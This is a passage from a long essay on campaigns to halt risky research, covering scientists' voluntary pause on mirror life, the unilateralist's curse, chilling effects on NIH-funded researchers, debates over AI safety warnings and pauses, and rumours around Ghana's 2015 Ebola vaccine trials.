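Open Philanthropy, which later ran the contest that Miller entered, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a staff member suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. In 2013 Esvelt had pioneered a gene drive, a way of spreading a genetic change through an entire wild population, and almost immediately argued against using his own invention for profit until there were proper safeguards.

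The more Esvelt read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how bodies fight them, the more worried he became. But he was not an expert in all of these subjects. One night in February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described the problem to Relman and hoped to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him. After returning home to California, Relman asked leading ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists about the problem, and none of them could reassure him either.

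Mirror bacteria troubled the researchers because organisms defend themselves largely by recognising shapes. An immune system has to detect an intruder before it can respond, and many of its sensors fit only molecules of the usual handedness. Most antibiotics work by binding to part of a bacterium and probably couldn't bind to the mirror version. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and amoebae might be unable to digest it. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, many of the scientists who later signed the warning initially thought a mirror bacterium would starve, because most of the sugar and protein around it would have the wrong handedness. They eventually concluded that it could find enough food without any handedness, such as some fatty acids.

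Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, and a group that included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024 they asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, thought at first that he could. He reasoned that mammals can make antibodies against any shape, so a mirror shape shouldn't matter. On closer study he realised that the cells that detect an infection might never trigger antibody production. Jonathan Jones, an English plant biologist, told The New York Times (2024) that it took him a while to take the idea seriously. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist in the group, said that they had all done their best to refute the hypothesis and had failed.

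In early 2024 Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass, whose speciality might provide a route to mirror life. At first he thought it couldn't be real. They went through the arguments and counterarguments, and Glass told Ornes that he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his work might lead. Adamala was also persuaded, and was embarrassed that she had not raised the danger herself. Both had the chance to look for mistakes in the argument before anyone asked them to take a public position, which is close to the approach Byrnes recommends.

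The group spent the second half of 2024 writing, and also briefed the people who would have to respond. They spoke to the White House, the NSF, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments, Brazilian funders and, indirectly, the Chinese government. Glass said they were trying not to blindside anybody.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life* appeared in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. It argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Its 38 authors included Esvelt, Relman, Hand and Cooper, but also Adamala, Glass and others who had spent decades on synthetic life, such as George Church and Craig Venter. Several had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Adamala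 and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells.

The mix of names behind the warning made it hard to dismiss. Some of the critics were giving up their own projects, so a funder could not easily conclude that they failed to understand the technology or were jealous of those who did. Critics from outside a field can rarely offer that kind of evidence, however good their arguments are.

Still, a wealthy outside funder helped prompt the field's decision by paying for the first inquiry and bringing the builders together with immunologists and ecologists. The funder, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that now organises much of the discussion. A sceptic could reasonably call this a well-financed campaign, although the organisers spent the money on asking experts to find the flaw and would have had no warning to publish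 if one of them had found it.

### From a private conclusion to public rules

The researchers who had been working toward mirror bacteria seem to have kept to their decision to stop. A team writing in Think Global Health reported that, to the best of its knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), written a year and a half after the warning, also reports no known group working on a mirror organism. A secret project would not appear in either account, but the people who wrote the warning know this small field well.

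From the start, the group planned to follow the paper with public meetings, including events in Paris, Manchester and Singapore (Stanford University, 2024). In 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

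By 2026 much of the discussion had moved from persuasion to enforcement. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board noted that laboratories had already built several of the parts needed for a mirror organism, and warned that further progress could make one cheaper and simpler to build. More people could then try. Persuading today's experts does little to stop someone who enters the field in fifteen years, or a government that wants a weapon.

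RAND, an American policy research organisation, put this problem to experts by describing possible futures, including one in which political tension led a country to develop a new biological weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many of them found the existing rules insufficient after considering the scenarios. In July 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. An international conference in Singapore discussed the subject again on 28 September.

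NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders coordinate to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology and require a risk assessment with every proposal. These are extrinsic measures in Baum's sense, but the field's leading members asked for restrictions before most outsiders had heard of the problem. If Baum's account is right, such rules should meet less resistance than rules imposed on researchers who think they have done nothing dangerous.

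Even so, there was no binding moratorium in early 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not adopted even a ban on research that would lead directly to mirror life, a step he thought should be uncontroversial.

Work that could make mirror life easier to create has also continued, some of it in Church's laboratory, even though he signed the warning. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) describes two advances that Church pointed to. One was SpudCell, a cell announced that July, which could feed, grow and replicate with only seven chromosomes and was a step towards a fully synthetic cell. The other came from Church's group, which had altered the way ordinary cells assemble proteins so that they could include non-standard building blocks. Neither project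 aims at mirror life, and both may have good uses. But some of the technology needed for mirror life is still being developed, even though the researchers agreed not to pursue mirror life itself.

### Scientists who remain unpersuaded

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose work on mirror molecules is some of the most advanced in the field, was not among the 38 authors. In 2022 he and Yuan Xu made mirror enzymes that could make mirror RNA from a mirror gene. Zhu thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early research is premature. According to Stephen Turner's summary in *Mirror Life* (2025), Zhu argued that chemists would have to synthesise thousands of complicated components, fold them correctly and assemble them in the right order, when nobody had yet built even an ordinary cell from its basic parts.

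Mirror molecules have promising uses. They resist breakdown in the body, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, and mirror enzymes might one day help degrade plastic. Zhu compares a ban now to banning molecular cloning before it led to recombinant insulin.

The comparison is a strong argument against banning mirror molecules, but the scientists who issued the warning did not want such a ban either. Their disagreement with Zhu is about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and nobody has yet made a complete mirror version. Adamala would not make one, because she thinks the remaining path to a living mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it could produce medically useful proteins much more efficiently than chemists can. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into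 a cell.

Persuasion has not settled this so far. Researchers agreed more easily about the organism, which nobody was close to making, than about the ribosome, which some laboratories want now.

Some scientists also question how dangerous mirror life would be. They point out that glycans, the carbohydrates that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones, already occur in left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranked mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted more study. McCarty and Moorhouse, who support the warning, note that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

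In the spring of 2026 Esvelt maintained that nobody had seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, a group mostly based in Barcelona, soon did so in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026). They modelled what would happen if mirror organisms entered an existing ecosystem and had to compete for food with the life already there. They found that mirror organisms would be held back by their dependence on nutrients that are scarce or have no handedness, and that established species would tend to crowd them out. They concluded that mirror organisms were highly unlikely to establish themselves widely.

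If they are right, the fear that mirror bacteria would take over soils and oceans is exaggerated. Their result is less reassuring about infection, because a bacterium could kill many people without dominating an ecosystem. Even a slow-growing one might kill someone whose immune system failed to detect it. The model also can't rule out that someone would engineer a hardier strain, which Esvelt thinks would be easy once the first mirror bacterium existed.

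Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism. Fady and a colleague ran computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. He now wants laboratories to test whether immune systems really fail to detect mirror molecules, and thinks the tests would not be hard.

Researchers who stop because an argument convinced them can be convinced by another argument to resume, and the Asilomar statement explicitly allows for this. Supporters of persuasion can count this as an advantage over stigma, but someone certain of the danger might worry that a few reassuring papers would be enough to restart the work.

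### How far the case generalises

Adamala herself has drawn parallels between mirror life and AI safety in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* asks whether the stakes in AI are too high for its developers to follow the biologists' example. Molecular biologists had also voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA work in 1974. But the mirror biologists had unusually little to lose by stopping.

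Researchers had little to lose by giving up the attempt to make a mirror organism. No company was selling one, and no investor was waiting for one. The American grant that funded the attempt was worth a few million dollars. No rival laboratory or country was about to succeed first, so researchers who stopped didn't have to fear losing the lead. The usual estimate was that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away. Those who stopped could continue working on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells, which already made up most of their work.

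Many AI developers, by contrast, earn a great deal from the work, and their companies and governments fear losing a race. Readers discussing the post on enmity cited Upton Sinclair's observation that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. One added that such a person may have a convenient blind spot rather than be lying. Persuasion does reach some AI researchers, as resignations from the leading companies show, but the companies can hire replacements. The mirror-life group had recruited so many of the people likely to build mirror life that few were left to hire.

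The argument about mirror life was also easier to check. It depended on questions that specialists already had evidence about, such as whether an immune sensor can bind to a mirror protein, and people with no stake in the project answered them. Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns how a system that doesn't exist yet would behave, and the people who know most about the closest existing systems usually work for the companies building them. That may be why Byrnes could find reasonable people who had heard the whole case and still disagreed.

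Persuasion was slow, too. The paper in *Science* came out more than five years after the NSF meeting and almost three years after the dinner with Relman. The 1992 letter was courteous and public, and the later authors considered it largely correct, but it achieved almost nothing until someone was paid to follow it up. A field much closer to producing something dangerous might not have that much time.

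The mirror life case does not test the claim that hostility backfires, because nobody organised a campaign to shame the mirror biologists. It is therefore unknown whether Adamala and Glass would have refused to change course if someone had. Their change of mind shows that persuasion can stop a project under favourable conditions. The belief that an attack would have prevented that change still rests on Baum's analogies, Byrnes's judgement and the reactions of individual researchers.

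The biologists had to give up little, and AI campaigners could still copy that feature of the case by asking developers to renounce superintelligence and keep working on narrower tools for medicine or science. An engineer whose product is already narrow would lose nothing by agreeing. A company that expects one increasingly general system to do all of these jobs would find the request much harder to accept, for much the same reason that Zhu does not want to give up the ribosome.

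## The case against campaigns to stop research

Ting Zhu objected to a moratorium on mirror biology partly because it might deprive people of useful medicines. Some people extend that objection to almost any campaign against research. They would leave decisions about stopping research to scientists, funders and the law, and their reasons apply even when campaigners are sincere and make no false claims.

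### Careful critics can still block good work

When a campaign stops a safe project, people lose whatever it would have produced. The loss is easy to overlook, because someone who dies of a disease never learns that an abandoned project would have led to a cure. People who think technology has done more than anything else to reduce suffering therefore want strong evidence of danger before anyone interferes with it.

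Even careful critics misjudge projects, and the more critics there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who want only what is good for everyone and who can each launch a project without the others' agreement. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but one person who overestimates it is enough to launch it. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the item.

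The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a project. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a veto, so a good resolution fails if even one of them misjudges it. Suppose each of N parties independently has a probability p of wrongly blocking a good project. The chance that none blocks it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

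If ten critics each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking a safe project, the chance that at least one of them attacks it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty equally careful critics, it rises to about 64 per cent.

The 5 per cent error rate is an assumption. Bostrom and his co-authors use a model in which the error rate depends on the project's true benefit. If that benefit is only as large as one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates, each party has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project harmful. Four parties, each with a veto, would then block it about half the time.

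Campaigners can reply that a critic still has to convince a funder, an employer or the public. If each attack had the one-in-sixteen chance of success from the earlier illustration, the ten critics would together derail the safe project only about 3 per cent of the time. Critics also read one another, so their errors are not independent. This makes it less likely that somebody attacks a safe project, but when one critic is wrong, many others will be too, and together they are more convincing than one critic alone. The arithmetic applies most directly to the supporting groups, because if a project has four funders or hosts that it cannot replace, any one of them can stop it.

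Critics can correct for the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that anyone who could block a project alone should raise their estimate of its benefits. The blocker's decision matters only when everyone else would have gone ahead, and in that case the blocker is probably the most pessimistic person in the group. Critics can also take a vote or pool their evidence, as the mirror-life group did before it went public.

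Armstrong thinks the curse is a serious problem mainly where society has no protection against mistakes. He says a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He worries more about rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI fits all three. When critics challenged the gain-of-function experiments on flu, he writes, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those methods suit ordinary research, but there is little reason to expect them to work when the risk is a small chance of a pandemic.

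This gives campaigners a stronger reply, because laboratories can make unilateral mistakes too. A laboratory that already has its money and permits can run an experiment without convincing anyone else. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment safe, the chance that at least one runs it is again about 40 per cent.

The two mistakes also differ in reversibility, because scientists can restart a safe project but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that would be fairly easy to reverse. An AI company would stop work on more capable systems, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals did not pause as well. Delay can still do irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a treatment. Unlike Irving's pause,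 a stigma has no set conditions for ending, and nobody can lift it simply by announcing that it is over.

Some people doubt that lone dissenters need more discouragement. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that dissenters have often done good. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already hold dissenters back. A reader of the post noted that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. A critic therefore has less reason to defer to researchers whose careers depend on the project.

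The cases of mavericks such as Galileo and Semmelweis support leaving unpopular scientists alone at least as much as they support unpopular critics who campaign to stop research. An earlier version of the paper by Bostrom and his co-authors discussed Galileo. He was the researcher, and the Church was trying to stop him. Semmelweis was also defending a new practice against hostile colleagues.

A movement also cannot control which of its members act. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in a forum run by the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

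### What happens to researchers nearby

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH director to justify ten grants, and a committee staffer then mistakenly sent his office a list of more than 250. These were held by 157 researchers and mostly funded work on sexual behaviour, drug use and other HIV-related subjects. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

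In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied what the researchers did afterwards. She interviewed 30 of them by telephone, for about an hour each, and used their answers to write a survey. In 2006 she sent it to all 162 researchers named in the dispute, and 82 (51 per cent) completed it.

About half (51 per cent) of the 82 researchers had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later grant applications. One wrote: "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24 per cent had changed the research itself, 7 per cent by reframing studies to make them less sensitive and 17 per cent by dropping studies or deciding not to renew them. The topics they avoided included condom use, abortion and childhood sexual abuse. Four researchers had changed careers, including one who left the country and one who left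 academic research. However, about 10 per cent said the attack had made them more determined to finish their work and publicise it.

Kempner says her study cannot prove that the controversy caused these changes. The researchers were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and she had no comparison group of researchers who had escaped attention. Nearly half did not respond, and some of them may have been too frightened, since three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena. Some of those who did take part were eager to complain. But she counted only the changes that the researchers themselves blamed on the controversy, and it is hard to dismiss all of them, especially since nobody had lost a grant.

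The attack also covered far more than the ten grants that members of Congress had meant to ask about. Republicans apologised for sending the longer list, but the people on it had already seen their names. Kempner did not study graduate students or researchers who were not on the list, so the wider effect could be larger or smaller than the one she found.

This chilling effect may also be stronger for some researchers than others. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten disputed conclusions in the survey, and men reported more than women on most of them. People whose views already differ from their colleagues' may need less pressure to keep quiet.

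Campaigners can fairly say that their complaint differs from Toomey's. He called the studies unworthy of public money, and the researchers assumed that the Coalition had compiled its list by searching a grants database for keywords. People who fear a particular experiment can be more precise, as the mirror-life scientists were when they exempted mirror molecules from their warning. Campaigners may also think that preventing a pandemic justifies losing some related research. Most of the researchers in Kempner's survey continued to study the same subjects.

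However, some studies continued under different names, and this should worry campaigners more than the dropped studies. Kempner could not check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because researchers had removed the words she would have searched for, often on the advice of NIH staff. A vague title does little harm when the study is about condom use. But if critics led virologists to describe dangerous experiments in harmless language, the work that most needs watching would be harder to find.

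### Warnings as advertising

A warning can raise a project's standing with investors and governments, and some critics think this has already happened with AI. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* argued that the AI safety community had created the race to AGI. The commenter called all the front-runners AI safety companies and pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field. A week earlier, a Peking University professor had told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI.

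ChatGPT was a product, though, and would probably have impressed investors and Chinese professors even if nobody had warned about AI. The commenter's point about who founded the companies is harder to dismiss.

The argument intensified sharply in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. Both Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public, and sceptics asked whether the warnings were helping them do so.

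Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risk may be real and the people warning about it sincere. He thinks the warnings sell the product anyway, because a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation sounds capable of everyday office work. He notes that Elon Musk and others raised a similar alarm in March 2023, in an open letter calling for a pause, and that it was followed by hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces the pattern back to 2019, when OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. The warning mainly made people curious, and the company eventually released the model.

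Others suspect a bid for favourable regulation. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan column written during a wider attack on AI safety advocates, points out that Amodei asked for outside audits but said nothing about making companies liable for the harm their products do. A large company can easily afford an audit and a start-up can't, but liability would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. It also objects that some of Anthropic's investors fund the groups that want AI regulated. By its account, Meta's freely available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and regulation could stop them catching up.

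Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) answers these charges and a third, that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. He argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In 2024, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now.

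He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, began campaigning in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, he was already hoping to make AI companies cooperate.

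Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be very stupid. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction and that some employees resign so they can speak, which would be odd if the companies wanted the publicity. The Townhall column itself mentions a report that Anthropic would list public backlash against AI as a business risk.

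This is good evidence against a plot. The survey is weaker evidence that the danger is real, and Grace answered several doubts about its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Academics also stand to gain from the idea that their field will transform the world. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that enthusiasts and pessimists both present AI as immensely powerful, and that journalists defer to both while ignoring critics who question that premise. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees with Alexander that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but sees no reason for others to believe the warnings.

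Alexander's evidence also doesn't refute Serazio's version of the charge, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Amodei may be the best example, since he feared superintelligence in 2013 and now runs one of the companies trying to build it. If fear of AI helps persuade able people that they should build it first, their sincerity makes the problem worse.

Campaigners have two reasonable answers. First, a warning might have given investors the idea of AGI in 2012, when few had thought about it, but by 2026 they could see for themselves what AI did. Second, the effect of a warning depends on what the speaker asks for. A company that says its product is dangerous and offers to handle it responsibly is inviting customers to trust it, while a campaigner who says that nobody should build the product is asking them to stay away. Whether regulation helps large companies also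 depends on what it requires. Licences and audits may well suit them, but a ban on superintelligence would stop them first. A pause, however, could also preserve their lead.

Opinion polls suggest that many people were worried about AI, not just more impressed by it. Mowshowitz reports a poll from autumn 2026 in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and another in which 64 per cent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. Nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings brought AI companies more money than they drove away.

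### Who has the right to decide

In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them as mostly men and nearly all white. If they had frightened the company into stopping, they would have made a decision for billions of people who had never heard of them. An elected government can at least hold hearings and consider evidence from both sides, and voters can remove it if it decides wrongly, which they can't do with a campaign.

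In the NIH dispute, the people attacking the grants lost by every official procedure but still got part of what they wanted. Kempner accepts that the public should have a voice in science, but asks how officials can provide one without teaching scientists to hide what they study.

Campaigners reply that the researchers have no mandate either. If an experiment could start a pandemic, or an AI system could kill everyone, it puts billions of people at risk who never agreed to it. On this view, the public never had a say in the research, so a protest outside a laboratory does not take the decision away from them. Even the Transformer article, which argues that the movement needs a broader membership, says that most people can do nothing to change the course of AI.

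Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to Scott Alexander. Alexander opposes calls for careful companies to stop on their own. He thinks that if a global pause fails, humanity's best hope may be for those companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. (*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes this argument and rejects it.) Buterin thinks Alexander's argument amounts to saying that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. He is uncomfortable with any small group making that choice for everyone else.

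Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that when several parties could each carry out a project alone, those parties could vote on whether it goes ahead. But if there are three such parties, two might be in favour while almost all of the millions of people affected are against, so it might seem morally better to let everyone affected vote. Restricting the vote to those able to carry out the project also excludes people who gave up that ability because they thought the project was wrong. In mirror biology, this restriction could eventually leave the decision to whoever had kept working.

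Polls give campaigners only limited support, because wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting a particular group to shame a particular company into closing. Even after a sharp rise, AI came 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, roughly level with crime, in a ranking that Mowshowitz quotes. Many people who tell a pollster they favour a halt may not have thought about what they would give up for it.

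The argument from consent would also rule out almost any technology if it required every person at risk to agree, because almost any technology endangers somebody who would refuse. Each of those people would hold a veto, which is the unilateralist's curse with billions of parties. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty with the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he stayed among the dead. Workable consent would have to come from something like a majority vote or an elected government.

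Campaigners who ask a legislature to stop the research can therefore answer most of this objection, because the legislature makes the final decision. Miller would find it harder to answer, because he thinks the law is too slow and wants to begin with investors, landlords and families.

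## Does the campaign have to be true? Rumour and its effects

People who take a campaign to investors, landlords and families never have to prove their case to a court or a parliamentary committee. If they are certain that a project could kill millions of people, they may wonder whether the story they use to shut it down has to be true. Much of the useful evidence comes from medicine. In Ghana, false stories about an Ebola vaccine spread before the government stopped the research, and the same happened in Burkina Faso with genetically modified mosquitoes.

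### Why rumours spread

In 1947 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a "basic law of rumor":

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. The formula multiplies i by a, so there should be no rumour if either is zero. People rarely pass on stories about things that don't affect them, and they have little use for a rumour when good evidence is available.

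American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* (2024) describes rumours that spread in 1954, when the United States was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. Residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their windscreens, and people in nearby towns then found pits in theirs. Some blamed vandals or sand fleas, and others suspected nuclear fallout. Within a week, the reports had reached the Seattle area. Drivers were seeing damage they had previously overlooked. The rumours faded once trusted scientists and local officials refuted the main theories.

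Allport and Postman adapted their formula from earlier work rather than deriving it from data on rumours. Later researchers kept ambiguity as a factor but changed much of the rest. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) argue in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* that people use rumours to make sense of unclear situations and to cope with threats, whether to their safety, their pride or their group. In early results from their experiments, people who imagined that a supervisor had betrayed their trust were much more likely to spread a negative rumour about that supervisor.

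DiFonzo and Bordia, following the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, note that a situation can stay unclear even when information is available, if people don't trust the source. A laboratory that people distrust can therefore attract rumours even if it publishes everything it does.

Some rumours are true. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, one rumour was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of petrol. Another was that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles, which was correct. Rumours can be especially valuable when officials are hiding something. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. Those who suspected the laboratory were right, but for more than a decade they had little firm evidence.

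Research that might cause a catastrophe matters to everyone and is hard for outsiders to assess, which are both reasons to expect rumours about it. But a safe vaccine trial can seem just as important and hard to assess to the people living near it, so it may attract rumours too.

### How honest campaigners think they must be

PauseAI, which protests outside AI companies, tells members in its *Communication Strategy* not to spread rumours or other vague or unverified information, because the group needs to stay credible. Its central claim already strikes many people as crazy, so it relies on surveys of experts and warnings from famous scientists. The strategy also tells members not to say that AI *will* take over, and not to give a date for AGI. These rules make the message less dramatic, but they also prevent critics from discrediting it when a predicted date passes.

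The same document forbids "tactical self-censorship". Some AI policy organisations play down their fears, or ask for less than they think necessary, so that officials will take them seriously. PauseAI objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to tell the truth.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe put this more harshly in a forum post. They had met many people who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported something milder. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe wrote that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy, because when so many people kept quiet, AI companies could call a moratorium extreme and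 politicians heard that most safety experts disagreed with it.

A commenter objected that most people would not call this lying and that the post used a loaded word to win the argument. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The commenter is right, provided the person admits to wanting $20 when asked. But Leahy and Gabe also complained about people who let an audience believe that they thought $15 was enough. If a legislator asks an expert whether the milder policy would make AI safe, and the expert gives a reassuring answer without believing it, the expert has deceived the legislator on the point that matters most.

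Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, worried instead that the public might misunderstand even honest campaigners. He feared that mass outreach would slow AI only by creating a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs that implies that AGI is risky", and guessed it would do more harm than good. A reader of lincolnquirk's thread had used almost the same phrase in 2012, but as an accusation.

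One reply to Shah is that voters don't need to follow the technical argument. AI companies are trying to build something smarter than people, leading experts disagree about whether this is safe, and an unnecessary delay would be a smaller mistake than extinction. Someone can support a halt for these reasons without believing anything false. This is a good reply, but it depends on the experts still disagreeing after examining the evidence. In Ghana, a list of questions from eminent scholars was enough to make experts look divided over a claim with no evidence behind it.

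### Ghana, 2015

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ghana had no cases, but two companies applied to test vaccines on healthy volunteers there, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in December 2014 and Johnson & Johnson in February 2015. One of the planned sites was Hohoe, in the Volta region, where researchers had already run more than 30 clinical trials.

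On 21 May 2015, the website of the radio station Starr FM reported what it called a "clandestine" attempt to experiment on midwifery students. Little happened until 30 May, when a small group, the Coalition for Ghana's Independence Now, issued a press release. It claimed that researchers would have to infect healthy people with Ebola to test the vaccine, that an outbreak was "100% sure", and that the manufacturers would wait while Ghanaians died and then sell the vaccine to the government at any price. About a week later, the regional branch of the governing party came out against the trials, and the matter reached Parliament. The health minister suspended both trials on 9 June, or on 10 June according to *Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana* (Thompson, 2021).

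Kummervold, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana*, analysed 139 online news articles from those months. A third of them (47) repeated the claim that the trials would cause an outbreak, and 27 contained a denial. The first statements defending the trials appeared more than a week after the press release.

The claim was false. The health minister, Alex Segbefia, told Parliament that the GSK vaccine did not contain the Ebola virus and could not cause the disease. The vaccine used a single Ebola gene, carried by a different virus that could not multiply in people. He also said that no trial had started and no volunteers had been recruited (Segbefia, 2015, *Statement to Parliament on the Proposed Anti-Ebola Vaccine Clinical Trials in Ghana*).

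Some of the other objections were fair. Several members of Parliament complained that officials had not consulted people thoroughly enough, and Segbefia conceded the same. The rules were partly at fault, because they barred the researchers from publicising the trials before an ethics committee had approved them. As a result, most Ghanaians first heard of the trials from a report that called them secret. A student told Starr FM that names were being collected but nobody was explaining anything. Critics also reasonably questioned the payment in GSK's trial, which was 200 cedis (about $50) and a mobile phone. Most thought it insultingly small, and some thought it large enough to be coercive. However, those who thought it too small often saw it as compensation for the risk of catching Ebola, when it was meant to cover volunteers' time and travel.

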